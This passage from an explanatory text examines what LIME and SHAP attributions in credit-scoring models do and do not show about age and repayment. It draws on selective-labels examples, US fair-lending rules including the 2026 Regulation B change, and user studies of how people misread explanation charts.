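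Although account age was a proxy for a person's age, the Board thought that removing it would be counterproductive because it was getting too little weight. Dropping it from the part of the model for clean records would have raised the scores of people under 30 in that group by an average of 5.4 points. When the staff dropped it, 46% of people's scores moved by at least a point in the direction that made prediction worse, and 30% in the direction that made it better. Using the age-neutral weights for account age instead almost eliminated young people's advantage, but it removed only about half of the disadvantage of people aged 62 or over, so other characteristics must have contributed to that disadvantage.

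Recent immigrants are the most interesting group for a causal question because they can be older and still have short US credit records. The staff defined them as people aged 30 or over who had applied for a Social Security card within the previous ten years. A 45-year-old who arrived three years ago, for example, has a US credit file like that of a much younger person. The Board found that recent immigrants have credit profiles like those of the young but repay like others their own age, and so do better than their scores predict. Their average score was 0.7 points higher in the ordinary model than in the age-neutral version, but it still understated how well they repaid.

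This is some evidence that a short record does not itself make people default. If it did, immigrants with short records should have repaid like the young. But the evidence is much weaker than an experiment would give, because people who move to another country differ from people who stay in many ways that a credit file does not record. The length of the record was also not the main reason for the low scores of the young. Part of the gap between people under 30 and people aged 62 or over arose because more of the young had thin files or past problems. Within the three parts of the model there was a further gap of 22.1 points, about half of which came from payment history, such as late payments.

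The study cannot show how ageing affects repayment. It covers a single 18-month period, so it cannot separate age from birth cohort. Everyone aged 62 or over in June 2003 was born before mid-1941. An age-neutral weight is also not a causal effect, because holding age fixed removes only one possible confounder, and the files contained no information on wealth, employment or education. About 17% of the original sample had no TransUnion score, usually because they had too few active accounts, and that group probably included many young adults.

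The Board built its own model. Commercial models use larger samples and divide borrowers into narrower groups, but the average scores for each age group were usually within about two points of the commercial ones. The data are more than twenty years old and predate the 2008 financial crisis. The 0.72 and the 0.97 may no longer hold, but a lender can repeat the test on its own records if they include dates of birth.

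### What US law allows

US law permits lenders to use age as a predictor without showing that it causes anything. The rule is part of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and now appears in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*. A lender generally may not consider an applicant's age, but it may use age as a "predictive variable" in a credit scoring system that is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", provided that it does not assign a negative value to the age of an elderly applicant. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) defines elderly as 62 or older. If a system gives points for age, applicants aged 62 or over must get at least as many as any younger group. The 2026 change to the rules on disparate impact, meaning neutral-looking criteria that disadvantage a group, left this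 provision in place.

The legal rule protects only older applicants. The scoring rule in the worked example for LIME adds 0.20 for applicants over 30. This could be legal, because a 70-year-old gets the same 0.20 as a 40-year-old. A lender may even use one scorecard for applicants under 30 and another for everyone else.

By contrast, the model of savings and careful habits in the previous section would apparently break the rule. It subtracts 0.02 for each year of age, so a 65-year-old gets fewer points for age than a 30-year-old. The deduction is there only to interpret savings correctly, but the rule concerns the value the system assigns to age, and accurate predictions do not excuse a violation.

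Different rules apply when a lender relies on judgement instead of a statistically sound formula. BankersOnline's *Credit scoring systems under Reg B*, a guide for the banking trade, explains that the regulation recognises only these two types of system, and that the test of statistical soundness matters only if a system considers age. In a judgemental system, a lender may use age only to assess some other relevant fact. The CFPB gives the example of a lender considering how soon an applicant will retire, to see whether their income will last as long as the loan. In another CFPB example, a lender looking at how long a young applicant has been in her job may take into account that she has only just entered the job market.

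In these examples, the loan officer has to identify how this applicant's age bears on her ability to repay, which is closer to causal reasoning than anything the regulation requires of a scoring system. A scoring system only has to predict well. The regulation also forbids lenders to use aggregate statistics about which groups of people are likely to have children, however accurate those statistics are. So a lender's lawful use of age is not evidence that youth causes default.

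### One applicant with a weight of −0.20

The 26-year-old applicant's explanation contained the line "age 30 or under: -0.20". Suppose her score is 0.62, and the model is accurate enough that 62 of every 100 borrowers with the same entries repay. Apart from sampling noise, LIME would give all 100 the same line, including the 62 who will repay. One of the 100 may have just signed a permanent contract, while another is about to lose her job. The lender did not ask about either, so the weight cannot distinguish them.

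If the applicant suspected that her age was lowering her score, the weight suggests that she was right. But it does not show that 20 of the 100 will default because they are young, or that she is less careful with money than an older person with the same income. It also does not predict how she will change. If the model uses a simple threshold, as in the worked example, her score will jump from 0.62 to 0.82 on the day she turns 31, even if her finances and her other entries are the same as the day before.

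Her chance of repaying, given only what is on the form, may really be 62%. That is a reasonable basis for setting an interest rate across thousands of loans, but it is the repayment rate for a group of people who gave the same answers. If the lender also asked for employment contracts, the woman with the permanent job and the woman about to lose hers would get different scores. Their age might then make no difference, as it made none to Lender A.

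## Historical bias in loan records

The 62% figure for the 26-year-old is only as reliable as the records behind it, and earlier lending decisions shaped those records. A lender may have trained its model on who got a loan instead of who repaid one. If it used repayment, it knows the result only for applicants who got a loan. Past refusals or harsh terms may also have made some people less able to repay, so even complete and accurate records can contain the effects of unequal treatment.

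### One history and two opposite attributions

Suppose 1,000 young and 1,000 old people apply for loans. In each group, 500 have a steady income. Those with a steady income repay 95% of the time and the others 65%, whatever their age. Age therefore has no effect on repayment, and 80% of each group would repay if everyone got a loan.

Loan officers asked about income at the interview but did not record the answer. They approved every old applicant, but only young applicants with a steady income.

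| | Applicants | Approved | Would repay with a loan | Repayments on file |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Young, steady income | 500 | 500 | 475 | 475 |
| Young, no steady income | 500 | 0 | 325 | no data |
| Old, steady income | 500 | 500 | 475 | 475 |
| Old, no steady income | 500 | 500 | 325 | 325 |

One analyst wants to automate the officers' work, so she trains a model to predict approval from age. Officers approved 50% of the young and 100% of the old, so the model outputs 0.50 and 1.00, and LIME gives "young" a weight of −0.50. Her colleague uses the 1,500 approved loans to train a model to predict repayment. Among these borrowers, 475 of the 500 young (95%) and 800 of the 1,000 old (80%) repaid, so LIME gives "young" a weight of +0.15.

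Both models fit their labels perfectly and both explanations are faithful, but the effect of age on repayment is zero.

The −0.50 does measure the causal effect of age on approval, since the officers would have approved the 500 young people they refused if those people had been old. It describes the officers' behaviour, so it is a mistake to read it as a fact about young borrowers.

The +0.15 bonus for youth arises because the officers discriminated against young applicants by holding them to a higher standard (approval is a collider here). Economists sometimes use such gaps to look for discrimination, but a gap can also appear when officers apply the same standard to groups with different distributions of risk.

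Using either model would lead to bad lending decisions. With a cut-off of 0.60, the approval model would refuse all 1,000 young applicants. That is worse than what the officers did, because they could at least see who had a steady income. The repayment model gives every young applicant a score of 0.95, including the 500 whom the officers refused. If the lender approves those 500 because of the score, only 65% of them will repay. Testing the model on held-out loans would not have revealed this error, because those loans also went only to applicants the officers had approved.

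### Selective labels and reject inference

In 2017 Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the *selective labels* problem. Past decisions determine which cases have a recorded outcome, and the decision-makers may have used information missing from the data. The paper's main example was bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge released that defendant.

The young would have a repayment rate of 47.5% if none of the 500 refused applicants would have repaid, and 97.5% if all of them would have. The old repay at 80%, so with these data missing, the rate for the young could be anywhere from 32.5 points lower to 17.5 points higher than the rate for the old.

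Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a way to evaluate a model despite this, called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. Suppose a different lender assigns applications to officers at random, and one officer approves 90% of applicants while another approves 70%. An analyst takes the lenient officer's loans and removes those with the lowest model scores until loans remain for 70% of her applicants. The lender knows how all the remaining borrowers repaid, so the analyst can compare their defaults with those of the strict officer's borrowers. This shows whether the model would choose better than the strict officer. It does not show how applicants whom even the lenient officer refused would have repaid, and in the example above every officer refused young applicants without a steady income.

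Lenders more often use *reject inference*, which means estimating how refused applicants would have repaid and retraining the model with those estimates. One version scores the refused applicants with the existing model. Another gives extra weight to approved borrowers who resemble them in their application data.

Both versions fail here because the refused young applicants have the same recorded details as the approved ones, so each version estimates that 95% of those refused would have repaid. The retrained model again gives youth a bonus of 0.15, which now appears to be based on 2,000 applicants instead of 1,500.

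Reject inference works when the file contains everything that affected both the officers' decisions and repayment, and when officers approved at least some applicants of every type. If the officers had recorded who had a steady income, the first condition would hold, but the second would still fail because no young person without a steady income ever got a loan. A model that adds separate contributions from age and income would still get the right answer, with 0.30 for a steady income and zero for age, but only by assuming that lacking a steady income matters as much at 25 as at 55, which no loan in the file can confirm.

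The lender could instead lend to some of the people it would normally refuse. Suppose it picks 100 of the 500 at random and 65 of them repay. Counting each of these 100 borrowers five times gives 325 repayments. Adding the 475 repayments from the applicants it would normally approve gives 800 out of 1,000, the correct 80%. The lender has to accept 35 defaults to learn this, but it no longer has to guess what the officers knew.

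None of these methods covers people who never applied. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), a legal challenge to new US lending rules, cites a 2024 government study in which testers posed as well-qualified small-business owners. Across 100 visits to 23 lenders, Black testers received less encouragement to apply than white testers, and staff more often steered them towards products they had not asked for. Someone who leaves without applying does not appear in the loan records, even as a refusal.

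### When the records are accurate

Suppose a lender approves everyone and records every repayment correctly. At any age, borrowers who owe 200 a month repay 90% of the time, and those who owe 260 repay 80% of the time. For years the lender has charged young borrowers the higher amount because its managers believed young people were unreliable.

In the records, 80% of young borrowers and 90% of older borrowers repaid their loans. The young defaulted more often because the lender charged them more. A model that uses age gives youth a weight of −0.10. Neither reject inference nor a better label would change this weight, because no outcomes are missing and the label is correct.

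Adding the monthly payment to the model would not help either. Every young borrower owed 260 a month and every old borrower owed 200, so the effects of age and payment cannot be separated, however many loans the data includes. If the lender now uses the score to set prices, it will keep charging young borrowers more, they will keep defaulting more, and next year's data will seem to confirm the model.

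Exclusion can have similar effects over a longer period. Someone refused by every bank at 22 may have to borrow from an expensive lender, and may reach 30 with no bank record and less in savings. A bank that first meets her at 30 would see only a thin credit file and a higher risk. The National Fair Housing Alliance warns in its complaint that models can "bake in" earlier discrimination and disparities in this way. This is a legal argument and does not measure how much of any real gap arose this way.

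### The same −0.10 from different histories

An attribution of −0.10 for youth reveals that the model uses age. An auditor who wants to know whether the lender did something wrong needs to know where the pattern came from, and very different lenders could have the same file:

- At one lender, 90% of each age group eventually repay. Collections staff give older borrowers extra time before marking a loan as a default, but mark young borrowers' loans at once, so the label is wrong for some young people.
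- Another lender charges the young 260 a month, and more of them default as a result.
- A third treats everyone alike, but its young customers entered work in a recession and have less money to fall back on.

Each lender's file records 80% of young borrowers and 90% of old borrowers as having repaid. The models and their explanations are also identical, but the lenders need different remedies. The lender with unfair collections staff should correct its labels, and the one with unequal prices should change its prices. The lender in the recession may have nothing to correct, though it could offer smaller loans.

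The auditor has to look outside the model to tell these lenders apart. Records of when collections staff marked each default would reveal the unequal treatment at the first lender, and a price list would reveal it at the second. An attribution can still give the auditor a reason to ask for those records.

### After the lender deletes the age field

A lender worried about discrimination may remove age from the model. The weight on age is then zero because the model has no age input to change, but the model may still treat young and old applicants differently.

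Suppose the model trained on approvals uses whether the applicant has a short credit history, instead of age, as its input. Suppose also that 90% of young applicants and 10% of old applicants have a short history, and that the officers ignored it. Among the 1,000 applicants with short histories, officers approved 450 of the 900 young people and all 100 old people, or 55%. Among the 1,000 with long histories, they approved 50 of the 100 young people and all 900 old people, or 95%. LIME now gives a short history a weight of −0.40.

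The average score is 0.59 for young applicants and 0.91 for old ones. This gap of 0.32 is smaller than the 0.50 gap when the model used age, but it remains because credit history acts as a proxy for age. Adding more features that correlate with age, such as years in the current job, would bring the gap closer to 0.50 and spread it over several weights, each small enough to look harmless.

The same change to the model trained on repayment gives a short credit history a weight of about +0.11. The weight is positive because loan officers had screened young borrowers for steady income, but a lender might take it to mean that inexperienced borrowers are safer.

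An auditor can find the remaining gap by comparing average scores across age groups. She needs dates of birth to do this, even though the model does not use them. To check whether credit history is only a proxy for age, she can compare applicants of the same age, as the Federal Reserve's staff did. In this example, the weight on credit history would fall to zero, but in the staff's study the weight on account age did not.

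### Accurate, causal and fair

A lender may answer that it needs to know who will repay, not why. If 80% of its young borrowers repay and 90% of its old ones do, a score that reflects the difference is correct, whatever caused the difference. A lender that ignored it would underestimate its losses, and would probably charge other borrowers more or lend to people who can't afford the loan.

For the lender that charges young people 260 a month, this is right, but only about prediction. It does not justify the model trained on approvals, which accurately predicts what officers used to decide, or the model trained on approved loans, which is accurate only for people the officers would have approved. A claim of accuracy therefore has to specify which outcome the model predicts and for which people.

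The prediction's accuracy also depends on the lender's behaviour. If the lender cuts young borrowers' payments to 200, their repayment rate will rise to 90% and the score of 0.80 will be 10 percentage points too low. The pattern predicted well as long as the lender kept the terms that caused it, so its accuracy was not evidence that youth itself lowered repayment.

Knowing what caused an accurate pattern does not settle whether it is fair to use it. Most people would object if the lender justified its prices by citing defaults that those prices had caused. It is harder to say what a new competitor should do when the same young people apply with damaged credit records, because the competitor did them no harm and faces a real risk of default. Two people could agree on every fact in this case and still disagree about what the competitor owes the applicants.

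### The effects test and the 2026 rule

For almost fifty years, Regulation B included a legal test for accurate but harmful criteria, called the *effects test* or disparate impact. A neutral-looking practice could be illegal if it fell disproportionately on a protected group, even if the lender intended no discrimination. The practice was still lawful if it met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet as well. A young applicant could have argued that the credit-history model failed this test, because a lender could predict repayment better, and give both age groups the same average score, by asking for proof of steady income.

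The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule of 22 April that took effect on 21 July, removed the effects test. The regulation now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for the test. The CFPB also deleted a comment noting that people could use it to challenge neutral factors in a credit score.

Intentional discrimination is still illegal. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by a consumer group that opposes the rule, reproduces the new commentary. The commentary still prohibits neutral criteria that serve as proxies for a protected characteristic if a lender "designed or applied" them with the intention of favouring or harming people on that basis. An attribution is weak evidence of intention. The line "short credit history: −0.40" would be the same whether the lender chose the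 feature to keep young people out or merely found it in the file.

The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" characteristics such as race, sex and age. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under employment and housing laws that refer to the effects of a practice, and the CFPB finds no such language in the Act. The Court has never decided whether disparate-impact claims are allowed in credit cases. The CFPB was also concerned that the disparate-impact test might push lenders to consider protected characteristics to avoid liability, and might deter them from trying cheaper or more innovative policies.

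Most of the about 64,500 comments that the CFPB received on its proposal opposed it. Critics argue that the Act's wording does cover effects, since the Supreme Court used "on the basis of" when it recognised disparate impact in employment in 1971. But the phrase comes from the Court's description of what the employment law required, so this argument is probably weaker than the one from the Act's history. A 1976 Senate report said courts were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices, and the National Fair Housing Alliance notes that in 1995 and 1997 Congress rejected bills that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination.

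The Alliance also objects that the CFPB gave no example of a lender balancing its decisions by race in the five decades the test has existed. Some changes that lenders did make were mundane, such as revising how they compared taxable with non-taxable income. Industry groups worried that lenders may stop looking for harmful criteria in their models, for fear that the CFPB will treat any correction as intentional discrimination.

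According to NCLC, other laws still allow some disparate-impact claims, including state laws and the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. But the Fair Housing Act does not list age as a protected characteristic, so a young applicant would have to rely on state law. State rules are also being challenged. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports that the association wants a federal court to strike down the state's rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices.

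Two lawsuits seek to overturn the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations filed the first in Washington, DC, on 27 May 2026. Two of the four are consultancies that help lenders detect discrimination and say they have lost work because of the rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The plaintiffs in Washington did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and the last brief there is due on 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, says the losing side will probably appeal and the Supreme Court may well agree with the CFPB.

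## Tests of attributions against known effects, and how people read them

With real loans, nobody knows the true effect of age, so an attribution can't be checked against it. Researchers can instead invent the rule that produces the outcomes, train a model on data from that rule, and check whether the explanations recover it. The simulated subscription business was a test of this kind, but its designers built it to contain particular failures. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) ran more neutral tests in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*. They used one simulated set of loan applications at first, and 81 datasets in a revised version of the paper. They also counted how often published research relies on the inference they were testing.

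### How often researchers make the inference

The original survey covered 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME. In 42% of them, the authors clearly drew conclusions about the data from explanations of a model, and another 15% were ambiguous. The revised survey covers 181 papers, and the share is 42.5%. People and a language model both classified the papers, and the researchers resolved the disagreements. Since 94% of the papers used SHAP and only 13% used LIME (some used both), this is mainly evidence about how researchers read SHAP.

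The practice is less common in leading journals. In the revised sample, nine (16%) of the 56 papers from three lists of such journals made the inference, compared with about 68 (54%) of the other 125.

Some of the papers turned the inference into advice. Wang and colleagues mention one that used SHAP to identify which smartphone features customers prefer, and another that used it to tell hotel managers what satisfies guests. One of their typical examples of the claims they object to recommends choosing features with a positive average SHAP value, on the grounds that those features have positive effects. For a linear model, this advice gives no basis for choosing features if the people in the sample are also the ones who define the average. Each SHAP value is the coefficient times the person's difference from the average, and those differences add up to zero, so every feature has a mean SHAP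 value of zero, whatever its effect.

The survey shows that many researchers treated a description of a model as evidence about customers, guests or borrowers. The 42% is not a count of false conclusions, since some of the claims are probably true, and some concern only associations, which are easier to support than causes.

### A loan rule known in advance

In the original simulation, 5,000 applicants had ten features each, and a linear rule in which age hardly mattered determined whose loan was approved. A neural network trained on the results predicted approval with an accuracy of 0.86. Using approval rather than repayment as the label was enough here, because the researchers were only testing whether the explanations would recover the rule they had written.

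They measured how well the explanations matched the rule on the sign of each feature's attribution, the ranking of features by importance, and the choice of top features.

SHAP did about as well as chance, which sounds damning but follows largely from its formula. Take the earlier model whose score rises by 0.005 for each year of age, with an average age of 41:

| Applicant's age | Years from the average | SHAP value for age | SHAP value divided by distance |
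| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 27 | −14 | −0.07 | 0.005 |
| 40 | −1 | −0.005 | 0.005 |
| 55 | +14 | +0.07 | 0.005 |

An extra year raises the score for all three applicants, but SHAP gives age a negative value for everyone under 41, the average age. If half of applicants are younger than average, the SHAP value has the same sign as the effect for only half of all applicants, even when the model is perfect and the calculation is exact. Dividing the SHAP value by the applicant's distance from the average age recovers the slope, and SHAP's results improved when Wang and colleagues made this kind of correction.

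The correction is sensitive to small errors near the average age. If an error of 0.01 changes the 40-year-old's value from −0.005 to +0.005, dividing by −1 gives a slope of −0.005, which has the wrong sign. The same error for the 27-year-old changes the slope only from 0.005 to about 0.004. Most readers of a SHAP chart would also not think to do this division.

LIME did not need this correction because the researchers turned binning off, so its weights were already slopes. It did better with more samples, which reduce random error, and with wider kernels. The benefit of a wide kernel probably depends on the rule being linear, since a linear rule has the same slope everywhere, while a neural network that approximates it will have small bumps. Suppose the rule adds 0.005 to the score for each year of age, but the network has a dent that lowers the score by 0.02 at age 32 and disappears by 35.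 Between 30 and 32, the network's score changes by 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01, so a narrow comparison finds a slope of −0.005 a year. Between 20 and 60, it changes by 0.20, which gives the correct slope of 0.005.

If the true rule had a threshold or a curve, a wide kernel would average over real differences. A lender doesn't know the shape of the rule its own borrowers follow, so it can't conclude from this test that wide kernels are better.

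Even if attributions were accurate on average, they could still be wrong for individual applicants. For one simulated applicant, John, the explanation gave marriage the wrong sign. An adviser who relied on it would be wrong about whether marriage helps or hurts applications like his, and would have no reason to suspect the error.

Wang and colleagues also tested the methods on real home-loan applications from Boston. Nobody knows the true rule behind this data, so they used regression coefficients as the reference. If an attribution disagrees with the regression, either could be wrong. Even if they agree, both could be wrong, because a confounder missing from the data distorts them in the same way.

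### What the target was

All of these tests compare attributions with *marginal effects*, meaning the change in the expected label when one recorded feature changes and the others stay the same. According to a footnote in the original version, marginal effects are not causal effects.

The difference hardly matters in the simulations, because the researchers generated the features and then calculated the label from them, which left no hidden confounder. A causal reading rests on four premises, and the simulations guaranteed two of them, that the label was the outcome of interest and that the association equalled the effect. The other two could still fail, because the attribution might not be faithful to the model and the model might not match the data.

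The failures are stronger evidence against the methods because they occurred under conditions that favour the methods. For the same reason, even a perfect result would not have justified a causal reading of real loan data, where a confounder may well be missing.

### Eighty-one datasets

A single linear rule is a narrow test, so in the revised paper Wang and colleagues varied the number of features, the strength of the correlations between them, the number of curved terms and the number of interactions. Each of these four factors had three levels, which gave 3⁴ = 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each. For each dataset, they tried several types of model and explained the one that performed best.

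They also changed how they measured direction. They now alter one feature and check whether its attribution moves the same way as the true outcome. For a linear model with coefficient c and average m, increasing x by δ changes the SHAP value by

c(x + δ − m) − c(x − m) = cδ

The average cancels out, so SHAP is no longer penalized for people on the wrong side of it. For LIME, the test multiplies the weight by a small change in the feature. If the true outcome barely changes, the attribution passes if it barely changes too. This is fairer for a feature like age in the original loan rule.

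To measure importance, they rank the features by the average size of their attributions and compare this ranking with the one the same method produces when it explains the true rule. This comparison is lenient, because any oddity in how SHAP ranks features affects both rankings and cancels out. They also average the direction scores over only the five features with the largest attributions.

On these measures, both methods did well on average, and SHAP recovered directions better than LIME. But on the worst datasets, LIME's direction score fell to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The rank correlation for SHAP's importance ranking also fell to about 0.5. That is better than chance, which would average zero, but too low to trust the order of the features. A researcher with one dataset and no access to the true rule would not know whether theirs was one of the bad cases.

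Explanations were better for more accurate models. An increase of five percentage points in accuracy went with an increase of about 0.10 in SHAP's direction score. But accuracy did not guarantee a good explanation. For each dataset, Wang and colleagues took ten models whose accuracies were within three percentage points of each other and ranked the features for each model. In one dataset with twenty features, the same feature ranked first for one model and eleventh for another. Most disagreements were smaller, and the average gap between a feature's best and worst rank was about a tenth of the number of features, or two places out of twenty.

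Many models can predict equally well while relying on different features, which is called the *Rashomon effect*. Of the properties of the data, correlation between features harmed the attributions most. Loan files contain many correlated pairs, such as income and salary deposits.

Averaging the attributions over the ten models somewhat improved SHAP's directions, and averaging LIME over repeated runs improved its directions and rankings, but bad cases remained with both kinds of averaging.

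A lender can at least check whether its own models agree. It can train several models, rank the features by their attributions in each, and calculate how similar the rankings are, all without knowing the true rule. Wang and colleagues tested how well this agreement predicts whether the explanations are right:

| | Correlation with correct importance ranking | Correlation with correct direction |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
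| Agreement between SHAP rankings | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| Agreement between LIME rankings | 0.70 | 0.22 |

So agreement is good evidence that the ranking is close to the true one, but only weak evidence that the directions are right. Agreement between the models' predictions is almost useless for judging the ranking, with correlations of 0.09 for SHAP and 0.02 for LIME.

The check can't detect confounding, which is a more serious limit for anyone interested in causes. In World 2 of the automatic-payments example, attributions from ten accurate models would agree almost perfectly about a feature that has no effect.

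Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers should use attributions to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them. They approve of a study by Zhang and Luo that used SHAP to find features that might help restaurants survive, then estimated the effects of those features with a causal method.

### Reading a sign as a direction

Applicants who receive an explanation usually know less about models than the researchers in that survey. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no formal training in machine learning and showed them a SHAP chart for Alex, who had applied for a higher credit card limit and had a score of 31. A neural network calculated the score using six features from a standard credit dataset.

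All nine interviewees correctly read from a SHAP chart which features mattered most to the score and whether the current value of a feature had helped or hurt it. They also had to say whether the score would rise if a feature increased, and what Alex could change to reach a score of 50. The chart does not show either of these, but four of the nine used the sign and size of a feature's contribution to infer how changing it would affect the score. One of them reasoned that the features with negative contributions must have low values, so "we need to increase them".

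The interviewee's reasoning fails because, under the SHAP formula, a contribution can be negative either when a helpful feature is below average or when a harmful one is above average. Suppose each recent loan application lowers the score by 2 points, the average person has made one, and Alex has made five. The contribution of his applications is −2 × (5 − 1) = −8. If he follows the interviewee's reasoning and applies for more loans, his score will fall further. The reasoning would work for a linear model if he knew that his value was below average, but he can't tell that from the minus sign alone.

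Seeing other explanations did not reliably correct the mistake. The interviewees later saw the SHAP chart beside two other explanations, including one that does show how the score responds to a change. Many kept relying on whichever explanation they found most intuitive, and some treated the others as confirmation of a wrong reading.

Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot to correct such readings and tested it online with 316 people. About half saw SHAP charts, and the others saw individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots, which show how one applicant's score changes as a single feature varies. Within each half, one group got only the explanation and a brief note on what it shows. A second group could question a chatbot that pointed out when the explanation did not contain the answer. The third had a fuller version, the Explanation Navigator, which also supplied a different explanation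 that did contain the answer.

Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. Six of the questions had no answer in the explanation, and the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table gives the share of these that people recognised:

| | SHAP chart | ICE plot |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Explanation and brief note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that points out the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
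| Chatbot that also supplies another explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Accuracy on the four questions that the explanation did answer was higher with the full chatbot (80.4%) than with the SHAP chart alone (67.6%). It should have been lower if the chatbots had merely taught people to answer "cannot tell" more often. Extra time is a more plausible explanation for the chatbot groups' results, because they spent five or six minutes longer on the study than the group with only a note. But it can't explain much of the difference between the two chatbots, whose users took about equally long.

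The 28.7% combines questions about the direction of a change, what an applicant should do, and whether a pattern holds for other applicants, so it does not measure how often people mistake a sign for a direction. The interviews are better evidence for that specific mistake, though four people out of nine is a very rough estimate of how common it is.

All ten questions were also about the model's score, so someone could answer them all correctly and still believe that a feature with a large contribution causes people to repay.

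### Explanations and beliefs about causes

Tešić and Hahn (2022) directly tested people's beliefs about the world in two experiments with 364 participants in total (*Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*). Rather than LIME, they used counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would alter the prediction.

In the first experiment, 93 people had to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. They considered nine factors, including an advanced degree, an office plant and a rented penthouse. A control group heard nothing about AI. A prediction group learned that an AI system had used these factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. An explanation group also read a sentence about each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

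For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they would expect people with the factor to earn more, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it in the hope of raising his salary. The two ratings separate association from causation, since someone could reasonably expect penthouse tenants to be well paid without recommending that Tom rent a penthouse.

The explanations made people more willing to recommend the factors than did either the control condition or the prediction alone (p < 0.001 for each). They did not detectably change how well people thought the factors predicted salary, compared with the prediction alone (p = 0.36). The explanations therefore changed people's causal beliefs about what would happen if Tom acted, without giving them a good reason to change those beliefs.

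Tešić and Hahn report a small effect, with an η² of 0.03, so differences between the groups accounted for about 3% of the variation in the answers. They considered the experiment underpowered and repeated it with 271 people in six groups of about 45. Half of the groups also saw a warning. For people who received explanations, the warning said that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations were about these correlations "and not about which factors are actually causing higher salary".

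Without the warning, the explanations again made people more willing to recommend the factors. Among people who saw explanations, those who also saw the warning gave lower recommendations (p = 0.01), which were not clearly different from those of people who had seen only a prediction.

The warning was only a partial correction. In this larger experiment, seeing the prediction alone also made people more willing than the control group to recommend the factors. The full tables in Tešić and Hahn's preprint show no detectable effect of the warning on people who saw only the prediction (p = 0.39). People who saw both an explanation and the warning still differed from a control group that had read a similar warning (p = 0.002). The warning seems to have removed the added effect of the explanations, but not the effect of hearing that an AI system used the factors.

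It is unclear how far this applies to LIME. A sentence about what would have happened if Tom had owned a plant prompts the reader to imagine Tom with a plant. LIME's line "age 30 or under: -0.20" describes no change, so it may prompt less causal thinking, but it looks like a measurement, which could make it more persuasive. Tešić and Hahn's explanations also came from an imaginary system, and all of them implied that the factor would raise the predicted salary.

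The wording of a warning may matter. In Xuan and colleagues' study, a note with the charts described what they show, and most people who had only that note still drew conclusions the charts could not support. Tešić and Hahn's warning named the mistake. The two studies measured different things, so this comparison is only suggestive, but a lender that wants to prevent a causal reading should probably state the wrong conclusion and say that it does not follow.

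In *Expl(ai)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) tested how LIME explanations change what people believe. Participants made decisions alone, with a model's predictions, or with predictions and explanations. Lay people played an investment game, and property professionals estimated asking prices for German apartments. The explanations changed how much weight people gave different pieces of information, and some changes carried over to related decisions. People were more inclined to revise their beliefs when an explanation fitted what they already thought, so existing misconceptions could survive or grow. If loan officers react in the same way, one who already considers young people careless will more readily accept a negative weight on age than a positive one.

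## What an attribution can tell an applicant or a lender

Attributions can be misread, but they are useful when someone only needs to know how a model reached a score. Lenders routinely need this, for example when they check a model for mistakes or tell applicants why they were refused.

### Checking the model and its data

Suppose a lender's training file has a column called "contact code", and LIME gives one of the codes a weight of −0.45, the largest in the list. The collections department enters this code after a borrower misses a payment, so the column predicts default very well in old records but will be blank for every new applicant. Data scientists call this a *leak*, because information about the outcome has leaked into the features. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard SHAP analysis of a real marketing dataset highlighted a leak. Finding a leak helps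 someone check a model, though it does little to help them find causes.

To find the leak, the lender only needs to know whether the model's score depends on this entry. Deciding that the model shouldn't use the entry requires knowing when staff fill it in. A small weight is less informative, since LIME can give a weight near zero to a feature that matters, and a proxy can replace a deleted feature. If the lender already suspects a particular field, it can test it by changing it in a few thousand applications and checking whether any scores move. Attributions are more useful for fields that nobody suspected.

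An applicant can also use an attribution to find a mistake in her file. If a clerk typed her income as 4,500 instead of 45,000, income will probably be near the top of the list of things that lowered her score. Here too, the attribution explains the score, and she recognizes the mistake because she knows her real income, which the model does not contain.

But some errors in an applicant's file do not show up in the attributions. Suppose the score rises by 0.005 for each 1,000 of income and the average income is 45,000. If an applicant earns 70,000 but her file contains 45,000, SHAP gives her income a value of zero, because the recorded figure is average. Correcting the figure would raise her score by 0.125. To find this error, she has to see the data in her file. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado must show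 customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and give them a way to correct inaccuracies.

### Suggesting what to study

A lender might see from an attribution that a model's scores fall when a loan's due date is more than a week after payday. Perhaps borrowers have spent the money by then, and an earlier due date would prevent some defaults. The attribution gives the lender a reason to test this by assigning due dates to new borrowers at random, but it doesn't show whether earlier due dates would prevent defaults.

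Attributions are better for suggesting possible causes to test than for ruling them out, because a cause that works through another feature may receive a low attribution, as one did in a simulation by Flaxman and colleagues. A lender that tested only its model's top ten features might never try a budgeting course that works by increasing people's savings.

### Reasons in a refusal notice

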